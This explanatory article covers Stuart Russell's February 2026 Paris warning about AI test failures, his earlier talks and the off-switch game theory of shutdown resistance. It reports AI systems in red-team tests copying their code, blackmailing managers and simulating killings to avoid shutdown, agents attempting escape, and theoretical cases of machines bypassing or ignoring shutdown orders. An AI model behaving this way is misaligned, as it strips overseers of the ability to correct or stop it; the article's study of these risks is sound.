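# Stuart Russell's "flashing warning signals" speech in Paris, February 2026

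## The speaker, the conference and the moment

On Tuesday 24 February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in Paris that artificial intelligence (AI) was producing "flashing warning signals" and that policymakers should act on them. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he saw these signals in the growing capabilities of AI systems, their behaviour and their performance in tests. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific body, hosted the conference with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a young non-profit society of which Russell is president. The speech is part of a debate, more than a decade old, about whether people can keep control of machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

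### Stuart Russell

Russell, a native of Portsmouth, England, studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in the 1980s and then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where he is still a professor. His research has covered reasoning with probabilities, planning, computer vision and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from watching what the person does. Students know him mainly for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. Many of the engineers whose products now worry him probably learned the subject from it. Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*, a speaker's biography, describes the book as the standard text in the field, used at 1,500 universities in 135 countries.

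Russell has warned publicly about AI since at least 2014, when he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published an article against complacency about superintelligent machines. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and in 2019 he set out his case for general readers in *Human Compatible*. The book attacks what Russell calls the standard model of AI research, in which people give a machine a fixed goal and measure success by how well it achieves that goal. Because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, a very capable machine pursuing an incomplete goal could do great harm while doing exactly what its makers asked. Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, learn it by observation and defer to human judgement because of that uncertainty.

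Alongside his research, Russell has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of the largest models for at least six months. He later signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. In *Newsweek* in January 2025, he described the contest to build human-level AI as a race towards the edge of a cliff. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave him its 2025 award partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety", according to Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

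Russell knew the technology as well as almost anyone, which is a reason to listen to him. But he had held his view of it since long before the systems he described in Paris existed. Anyone who has predicted a danger for twelve years may be quick to recognise it, which is a reason to examine the test results and incidents directly.

### The association and its two conferences

IASEAI grew out of disappointment with governments. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with the association, traces IASEAI's origins to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. CDAC says momentum towards international cooperation then stalled. In May 2024 a steering committee under Russell set out to create a civil-society voice on the subject, and it incorporated the association as a non-profit that November.

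Russell described the association in New Delhi in February 2026 as a "global, democratic, scientific and professional society", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said it had several thousand members and close to 200 affiliated organisations. Its council and committees include people whose agendas sometimes differ. CDAC lists Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as members of a single committee. The words "safe and ethical" in the association's name reflect that breadth. Some members worry mainly about machines escaping human control, others about discrimination, disinformation or children's attachment to chatbots.

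IASEAI has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's grant notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published on 1 February 2025, days before the association's first conference, recommends $1.85 million in general support. A second notice under the same title (2026) lists $1.95 million and is dated 17 July 2026, almost five months after the Paris speech. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an anonymous summary of a January 2026 IASEAI webinar, says the association accepts no gifts from corporations. If that is right, the AI industry did not pay for Russell's platform. But the institute is hardly neutral, since it issued the 2023 letter calling for a pause and Russell sits on its scientific advisory board.

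The grant notices give the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Russell had used similar language shortly before the first conference, when he told the news agency AFP, in an interview that The Standard of Hong Kong carried, that AI must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm. A guarantee in Russell's sense is much harder to provide than a good test result, because it needs an argument that covers every case. Testers can try a system ten thousand times, find nothing wrong and still not know what it will do on the next attempt. Today's systems would therefore fall short of his standard even if they passed all their tests.

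The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, gave a keynote. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* also lists Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among those present. CDAC's figure of "thousands of participants" probably includes people who followed the livestream. Russell opened the meeting. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* reports that he saw two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI, and said that the world was pursuing a third. He compared humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that has to stay in the air forever, in an industry with no safety standards. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) recounts that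 the meeting closed with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and company leaders.

In 2025, as far as reporters recorded, Russell complained that standards were missing. In his speech a year later, he pointed to results he did not like from tests that AI systems were undergoing. The later claim is easier to check, and it can be wrong in more ways.

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris, and Russell spoke on its first day. Four days earlier he had told the audience in New Delhi that more than 1,300 people had signed up for it. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Both figures could be correct, because officials, campaigners and company staff also register for such meetings, and some people who register never come.

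Bengio and Hinton spoke again. Much of the programme, though, was academic work on less apocalyptic subjects. *IASEAI'2026 Conference*, an account from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes GRACE, a design for keeping an AI system within moral limits. One component learns logical rules from a human instructor's feedback and uses them to work out which actions are permissible. A second picks the most effective of those actions, and a third monitors for breaches. The researchers illustrated the design with an AI therapy assistant. DFKI also helped to run a workshop on what makes human oversight of an AI system effective and how oversight differs from merely having a person somewhere in the process.

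Russell's warning about control was one part of a broad programme, and other sessions dealt with rules and rights. In *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*, Werner (2026) announced a full-day governance workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?". Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms at which researchers presented indexes of AI's effects on human rights and democratic values. *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, from Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, highlights the call for international "red lines", meaning behaviours or capabilities that a rule forbids whatever their benefits.

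UNESCO's role in the conference is not entirely clear. The Star calls it a host alongside IASEAI, while DFKI and Forbes present the event as IASEAI's own conference and mention UNESCO only as the venue. UNESCO has a stake in the subject because it adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Its officials were promoting that recommendation at the New Delhi summit the week before, according to Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026). Neither co-hosting the conference nor providing the venue amounts to endorsing what a speaker said there.

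### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Russell warned policymakers at a time when many of them had turned to other aspects of AI. The Bletchley Park summit of 2023, which China Daily calls the first major intergovernmental conference on frontier AI, had focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems. There and at a second summit in Seoul in 2024, large AI firms made specific commitments to let a new network of government safety institutes test their systems.

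The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, focused less on safety than the earlier ones. France and India led it jointly, and nearly a thousand people from business, government and civil society attended the first day. An AI for Good report on the website of the UN's telecommunications agency sums up the summit's approach to safety as "tools not rules". An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald complained that the 799-word final statement dwelt more on economic opportunity than on the measures governments had begun at the earlier summits. Even so, the United States did not accept the statement, and its vice president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Two commentaries from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, also describe a shift away from safety. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts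 the earlier summits' tight focus on safety with a meeting that doubled as a successful fundraiser, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a pivot to "boosterism".

These are the judgements of people who wanted more attention to safety, and they leave out the scientific side of the Bletchley process, which carried on. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed it. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that the report was originally meant to give governments a shared evidence base, because they had many questions and little agreement on the technical facts. Russell's complaint in Paris makes most sense in this context, with researchers giving governments more evidence about the risks while the summits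 gave those risks less attention.

The fourth summit, in New Delhi, took place the week before his speech. Russell attended, and NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) reports that he told AFP technology chiefs were in an arms race that amounted to "Russian roulette" with humanity. Safety was still on the agenda, and on Friday 20 February IASEAI co-hosted a session there with AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials and researchers together around such summits. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told the session that governments and companies should occasionally slow down, and even pause, to test and audit systems. He also said that 25 organisations in nine countries had published accounts of how they manage AI risks under a voluntary international code. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, acknowledged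 that a small state can do only so much, since the technology its citizens depend on comes from elsewhere and it does not always get to set the rules. Russell's conference in Paris opened the following Tuesday.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI, which is one reason their forecasts differ so much. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of February 2026 had successors within months.

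An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. If someone wants a day trip to Lyon for under 100 euros, an ordinary chatbot gives advice. An agent opens the railway's website, compares the trains, fills in the passenger's name, pays with a stored card and adds the trip to the calendar, choosing each step based on the one before.

The errand also shows the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. This agent can spend its owner's money. If the cheapest seat costs 140 euros, one agent will stop and ask, while another with the same abilities will buy the ticket.

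A safety test gives a model the chance to do something dangerous or forbidden so that testers can see whether it does. For the booking agent, they might build a mock railway site with no seat under the limit and run the errand several hundred times. They can order the agent to overspend to learn whether it can, or leave the option open without mentioning it to learn how often it chooses to, at least under those conditions. A headline about a model "failing a safety test" could refer to either result, and the two call for different responses.

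Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. An agent that buys the wrong ticket is far from this, because its owner can cancel the card and close the program. Russell fears systems that are capable enough to prevent such intervention and inclined to do so.

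## What Russell said, and how much of it is on record

The only known account of the Paris speech is a news report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, and the available copy breaks off after two paragraphs and a picture caption. No transcript, slides or recording has turned up, and fewer than forty of Russell's own words from that day are on record. The report reads like a wire story. AFP may have written it, since it had interviewed Russell in New Delhi a week earlier, but The Star's copy credits no agency. A recording may well exist, because IASEAI's website had recordings of its first conference (ICT4Peace, 2025). Forbes wrote that researchers came to the 2026 meeting to name "precisely and on the record" what was going wrong with AI.

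### The hypothetical

Three of those words are "flashing warning signals". The rest of that sentence, including the point that the signals should prompt policymakers to act, is the reporter's paraphrase. The other quoted words come from a thought experiment. Russell asked his listeners to "imagine, just hypothetically, that the world was engaged on developing something like AGI" and had put tests in place. Then he asked them to "imagine if those systems started failing all those tests and behaving dangerously". The quotation ends there, so his conclusion is available only in the reporter's paraphrase.

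The only evidence Russell is recorded as citing in Paris is in the caption under a stock picture, which mentions AI agents "escaping or plotting to escape human control". The caption introduces these with "issues like", so he probably gave other examples too. The phrase also covers two very different events, an agent producing an escape plan, which testers can read and act on, and an agent running somewhere its owners cannot reach it. The caption gives no model, laboratory or date, so matching it to a particular experiment would be guesswork.

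Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world is trying to build AGI. (Factual.)
2. People have set up tests to find out whether the systems they build along the way are dangerous. (Factual.)
3. The systems are failing those tests and behaving dangerously. (Factual.)
4. Failures of this kind are good evidence that more capable systems would do serious harm or escape control. (Factual, and absent from Russell's quoted words.)
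5. When such tests go badly, governments ought to act. (A claim about what governments ought to do.)
6. Governments therefore ought to act now. (The conclusion, also about what they ought to do.)

Most people, asked about Russell's hypothetical in the abstract, would agree that a world in this position should do something about it. They can then resist the conclusion only by disputing the facts. But the imaginary case is simpler than the real one. In Russell's story the tests come first, everybody knows what failure means, and the systems fail every time. Real tests vary in quality, testers disagree about what counts as a failure, and a model may fail one test and pass the next. Taken literally, a single pass would refute "all those tests". The argument still holds without the "all", but it then depends on which tests the systems fail and how often.

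The reporter's phrase "performance in tests" is also ambiguous. A high score on a test of hacking skill and a bad result on a safety test can both be warnings, for opposite reasons. The hypothetical makes clear that Russell meant failures, at least in that passage.

Russell wants guarantees that no test can give. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, an undated talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, he argued for systems "safe by construction", which would need no testing if their designers had done the job properly. That position is compatible with a speech about test results, since he can take bad results seriously while distrusting good ones.

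In his recorded remarks in Paris, Russell does not address a harder problem for him, which is how to get from a staged failure to a real danger. He also does not specify what "act" means. Someone could accept every factual claim in the list and still think that the developers should deal with the problem, or that governments should first pay for better tests.

### The weeks before Paris

Russell had spoken about these subjects in Munich, online and in New Delhi over the previous six weeks, and much more of those talks is on record than of the Paris speech. They are evidence of what he thought when he reached Paris, but they don't show what he said there.

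| Date (2026) | Setting | Central claim | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 January | Stage interview at the DLD conference, Munich | AI systems misbehave when testers give them a reason to | Organiser's video; a listener's column, mostly paraphrase |
| 23 and 29 January (publication) | Interview with Handelsblatt, given at DLD | A 25% chance of the breakthroughs AGI needs, a 75% chance that the bubble bursts first | Questions and answers in print |
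| 29 January | IASEAI webinar | Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of systems that nobody understands | Anonymous summary with quotations |
| 17 February | AFP interview at the AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Governments are letting companies play "Russian roulette" with humanity | Agency story with quotations |
| By 19 February | NDTV's summit, New Delhi | People seem to be losing control already | Broadcaster's report with quotations |
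| 21 February (posting) | Conversation with Shoma Chaudhury for Synapse | Nobody should build superintelligence before knowing how to control it | Title and introduction to a video |
| 24 February | IASEAI conference, Paris | Systems are failing tests, and policymakers should act | Two paragraphs and a caption |

The Handelsblatt interview explains why failed tests matter so much to Russell. It appeared in English as Bomke's *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (2026) and six days later in German in Handelsblatt (2026), a German business daily. Russell recalled that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?". At the time he assumed that dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find ways to prevent the harm once the risks became visible. He began to doubt this during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, when he saw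 that a route to AGI might emerge. In the hypothetical from his 2026 Paris speech, the risks have become visible but researchers have not found a way to prevent the harm.

#### Test results

The fullest account of test results comes from Russell's session in Munich with Kenneth Cukier, deputy executive editor of The Economist. DLD's *How Not to Destroy the World With AI* (2026) is a video of the session. Tanit Koch, who works for the conference's host, Burda Media, described it in a column, *Germansplaining*. She reports on "red teaming", experiments in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. She writes that an AI system given a reason to behave badly "invariably does", and that systems will try to copy their own code, blackmail managers, kill people and even launch nuclear strikes to avoid shutdown. The killings and launches can only have been simulated, though Koch does not say so explicitly.

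"Invariably" may be her word and not his. It is as sweeping as "all those tests" in the Paris speech, and a single well-behaved model would disprove it. Her account does include a condition missing from the Paris quotation, that the testers supplied the motive. A system's blackmail is weaker evidence about ordinary use when testers have arranged for blackmail to be useful than when it happens during routine office work. Koch also reports that Russell cited a case no tester had set up, transcripts in which a chatbot that knew a child was suicidal offered to keep the child company during the act.

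#### How close AGI is

Russell was less sure that the industry would succeed than the Paris hypothetical might suggest. He told Handelsblatt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were reaching their limits. Newer "reasoning" models, which combine a language model with a systematic search through possible lines of thought, came closer to AGI, but he doubted they would be enough without further ideas, which he declined to describe. His gut feeling was that those ideas had about a 25% chance of arriving in time. Otherwise the bubble would burst, because the revenue from existing abilities could not justify the investment. He considered success in some ways the worse outcome, since it would produce systems more powerful than people, with no method of controlling them.

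A month before Paris, Russell thought the companies were three times as likely to disappoint their investors as to get the breakthroughs they needed. A one-in-four chance of building something uncontrollable is still high, so the estimate doesn't make him complacent. But it limits what the "growing capabilities" in The Star's report can mean, since Russell could believe that AI was improving quickly and also that the current method would stall short of AGI. His estimate was an admitted hunch about the technology of January 2026.

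His second worry about capability, almost the reverse of the first, was that AI systems would do damage because they are less able than managers believe. At the IASEAI webinar, according to Stellar Moments, he brought up Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer service staff with AI and reversed the decision six months later. He predicted that organisations would overrate AI systems, put them in people's jobs and "just gradually fall apart".

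#### Other ways to lose control

Agents escaping, the danger in the caption, is one of the routes to losing control that Russell described that winter. In the Handelsblatt interview he imagined another, in which shareholders decide to get rid of the chief executive because a competitor has already replaced its own with an AI system. Such a system would have read every news feed in the world and answered a thousand emails in its first three seconds. One company after another would follow under economic pressure. At the webinar he added that if such systems had the wrong goals, the consequences could be severe. He told AFP in New Delhi that companies were "creating human imitators", and that the natural use for an imitation human is to replace a human.

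In this story people hand over control one decision at a time, and each decision looks sensible. A test for escape attempts would not detect this, because the system never has to attempt anything. Koch reports that in Munich Russell also mentioned persuasion, saying that dictators have won power through speech and that AI already speaks directly to billions of people.

Russell made his strongest statement at a summit that the broadcaster NDTV held in New Delhi. NDTV's *We Are Losing Control* quotes him as saying, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." The headline omits "seem to be in the process". He said this no later than 19 February, when Kerala Kaumudi's *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026) covered his appearance. His examples were an AI agent that publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code,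 and emails he receives from AI systems claiming to be conscious and demanding rights. He described the behaviour in both cases as spontaneous.

The emails are weak evidence. Somebody must have given each system the means to send email, and probably some instructions. The recipient cannot tell from the message alone whether the demand for rights began with the system or with its owner. In Koch's account of the Munich session, the claim is stronger: AI is lobbying for political rights so that people will not turn it off. No email could establish that motive. People can still switch off a system that sends odd emails, so if they are "in the process" of losing control, these examples belong to a very early part of it.

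#### Why a failed test might matter

Before Paris, Russell had argued that a failure in a staged test is worrying because nobody understands the systems well enough to dismiss it. In Munich he said that the companies and university researchers behind the technology "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work", because they grow them instead of designing them. He described training as telling the system "good dog" or "bad dog".

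At the webinar he made the point with birds. Suppose the aviation industry had never built aeroplanes and had bred enormous birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for safety guarantees, the companies reply that they cannot give any, since they do not know how the birds work. They concede that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. Russell concluded that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" might never be an acceptable way to build AI, because it cannot support the guarantees that people need. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts inside a model.)

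The analogy does explain why a bad result is hard to dismiss. If an aircraft part fails, engineers can find the crack and check whether other parts have it. Nobody can yet do the equivalent reliably for a large AI model. But not knowing why a system attempted blackmail in a test also means not knowing whether it would do so outside one. Russell's answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the risk is low before releasing the product. That is a reasonable rule, and aviation and medicine have versions of it. It is also a view about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, so part of his factual case rests on a judgement about what governments should require.

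#### The odds of extinction

The numbers he quotes need similar care. In Handelsblatt he said that the AI companies themselves put the chance of human extinction, if they succeed, at 10, 20, 25 or in some cases 50%. He named Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, whose estimate runs from 5 to 50%. A range that wide is very uncertain, and a former chief executive's opinion doesn't show that the company holds the same view.

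According to Koch, Russell compared such figures in Munich with the risks that society tolerates. He said people accept a one-in-a-million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown and might accept one chance in 100 million of extinction through AI. Some chief executives acknowledge a chance nearer one in 10, which he said is too high by a factor of 10 million. His arithmetic is right, but the two figures probably cover different periods. At the webinar he gave the one in 100 million as a chance per year, while the executives' figures presumably cover the whole enterprise. Spread over 20 years, a 10% risk comes to about one in 190 a year, which is still some 500,000 times too high by his standard. The weakest part of the comparison is the one in 10 itself, because nobody has a method for estimating it.

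#### Why governments

The most widely repeated phrase from these weeks was "Russian roulette", though its several appearances go back to one interview, which Forster (2026) wrote up for AFP in *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. NDTV carried the story on 17 February, and Bove (2026) retold it for Fortune a day later in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's life. Chaudhury (2026) put the stake at 3 trillion dollars in *Don't produce superintelligence until you know how to control it*, when she introduced her own conversation with him three days before the Paris speech.

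He also told AFP why he was appealing to governments rather than to the companies. He believes the chief executives of the main companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire anyone who tried. Some had said this in public and others had told him privately. If he is right, the companies might all prefer to slow down together, but none can go first, and only an outside authority can make them all do it at once. This is the best argument in any of his statements that winter for why governments in particular should act.

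The private conversations are impossible to check, and an executive risks nothing by saying he would gladly slow down if someone forced his rivals to do the same. Russell himself had given grounds for doubt at the January webinar, where he complained that technology companies publicly ask for regulation while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate the European AI Act", the EU's main law on AI. Executives who truly wanted everyone to slow down together would have little reason to fund that lobbying.

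## Theory: why a capable system might resist being switched off

Russell had been explaining in print for about ten years why an AI agent would try to escape human control, though he is not on record as giving that explanation in Paris. He argues that a competent machine with the wrong kind of goal should be expected to attempt escape and to show shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays its shutdown.

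### From a fixed goal to self-preservation

Suppose that a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, and that it picks whichever action makes success most likely. If it can foresee that someone may switch it off on the way to the café, and can easily block the switch, it will do so because that raises its chance of getting the coffee. It would do this even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats his short version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

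*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) traces the idea that a capable system might resist being switched off to Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, and Bostrom argued that survival helps with a wide range of final goals. The argument does not assume that the machine is conscious or malicious. Russell criticised incomplete goals in *Human Compatible* and again in *If We Succeed* (2022), and such goals give people a reason to switch a machine off. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference.

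It is less clear how strong the incentive would be in any particular machine. According to Clark, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) make it optimal to keep options open, which a machine that is off cannot do. But the theorem is about most possible goals and perfectly optimal behaviour, and so does not closely describe any system a company has trained. *The shutdown problem* (2024), a decision theory paper, presents three similar theorems. They show that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even to their own disadvantage.

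The philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes the basis of the argument. He concludes that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we should put the odds that it would make choices promoting its own survival at no better than even. Clark replies that an early shutdown hinders any goal that requires the agent to keep running for a while, whatever the odds across all conceivable goals. That reply seems right for commercial AI, because customers buy agents to finish tasks and tasks take time. Clark concedes, however, that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what a machine will do, since it may have some reason to block its off switch and a much stronger reason to leave it alone.

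### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering a single action worth an amount U to the person, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot aims to produce as much value for the person as possible, but it knows only how likely each possible value of U is.

1. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait.
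2. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U,0). The robot has to decide before it knows U, so what counts is the expected value, E, an average weighted by the probabilities. Waiting has the expected value E[max(U,0)]. Without waiting, the robot must make one choice to cover every case, either acting, for E[U], or switching off, for 0. The better of those is max(E[U],0). The central result is that

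E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

For any value of U, max(U,0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful.

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, a system that acts without asking has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If it lets an informed person decide, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an expected value of 8. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

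Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten. In the good case, the robot gets permission nine times out of ten, which contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. In the bad case, the person wrongly says yes one time in ten, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4. Waiting is now worth 6.8, still well above the 4 the robot would get by acting alone. Acting alone would be better only if the person erred more than one time in three.

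A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 does better by acting than by waiting. Acting yields 10, while waiting yields 9 on average, because one time in ten the person will stop a good action by mistake.

| Robot's choice | Unsure of U, person never errs | Unsure of U, person errs one time in ten | Certain of +10, person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | 4 | 10 |
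| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 8 | 6.8 | 9 |

The last column shows the coffee robot again. It is trying to help, but it bypasses the person because it is certain of its objective and treats every press of the switch as a mistake. If the action is really worth −20, the robot still takes it and causes the damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also concludes that, with a fallible person, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

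The fixed error rate of one in ten follows *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which shows that any kind of irrationality in this choice can be reduced to a probability of choosing wrongly. The original paper assumes that people err more often when little is at stake, and it finds the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's job is clear and the toddler's judgement is very poor, so nobody would want the car to give the child an off switch.

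A robot that is overconfident about what people want is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty keeps it from achieving much. If an agent booking a day trip asked permission before every click, it would be very safe, but its owner would soon go back to booking by hand. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build more confident agents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that many researchers have found it hard to design agents that are both useful and willing to shut down.

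### Does the remedy work?

The obvious difficulty for Russell's proposal is that a machine becomes less uncertain about what people want as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such a machine would do better to observe people until it had learned what it could from them, after which it would have no further use for their corrections. In the worked example, if the person is wrong one time in ten, the robot stops asking once it is about 95% sure that the action is good. If the person is never wrong, the robot never has a reason to bypass them, but the benefit of asking shrinks towards zero as its confidence grows.

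A machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting, as defenders of the proposal can answer, but people want an off switch in case it has learned something false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a commentary on the dispute between Russell's Berkeley centre and its critics, describes a hypothetical machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but only about which colour people prefer.

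*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could cause the same problem. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to gain the person 2 units of value or lose them 50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the disaster as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and ignores an order to shut down, because it feeds everything it learns from the person into the wrong reward function. Across all machines, disaster follows in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 units gained in the best outcome.

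Carey then tries some fixes. Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown order works until he gives it a way to avoid the places where the button operates. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine switch itself off when nothing is wrong. He prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes, and thinks designers could probably fit one into Russell's framework.

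In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the theorem's assumptions about rational choice. The theorem requires a machine that maximises expected value, is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability and can read people's preferences without error. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real machines would have to approximate it. A machine that allows for its own updating errors can have good reason to refuse free information.

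His simplest case adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob's estimate of what the booking is worth to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises it to 40.5 if she answers accurately. But if her answer misrepresents her real preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking, and people misreport their preferences more often than that.

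One reply is that Rob is right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Russell co-wrote, concludes that a robot with a perfect model of its owner can always do better than one that obeys blindly. The same paper finds that a robot whose model omits something the owner cares about is less obedient than it should be. This finding supports Neth, who argues that whether Rob defers depends on the beliefs it starts with. Neth adds that getting those beliefs right is presumably as hard as writing down the right goal, a task Russell's proposal was meant to avoid.

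Some of the results most awkward for the proposal come from Russell's own centre. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Russell, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code is written for. New code crashes an old computer, while old code on a new computer merely fails. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks her first, but 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and checks with her only about new code. A machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, even when the person is perfectly rational and the two share the same goal.

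Most of these objections weaken Russell's proposed solution but not his account of the problem. If even a well-meaning and uncertain machine may bypass its owner, resistance to shutdown is more plausible. But Russell asks developers for guarantees, and the off-switch game does not yet provide one when its assumptions don't hold.

### Do language models fit the theory?

The robots in these papers choose actions by calculating expected value. A language model starts out as a program for predicting the next word of mostly human writing, and Neth acknowledges that nothing in its architecture obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising anything. Even some people who fear goal-maximisers distinguish them from language models. The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is about agents built on reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, and calls language models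 profoundly different. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects the main arguments that a system trained purely to imitate people could cause human extinction.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that language models learn to imitate people and may absorb human goals in the process. He called this "worse" than having fixed objectives, because nobody knows what the goals are or when they might become active. On this account, a model might resist shutdown because the people in its training text resist death. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers suggested a similar origin for models' efforts to preserve one another.

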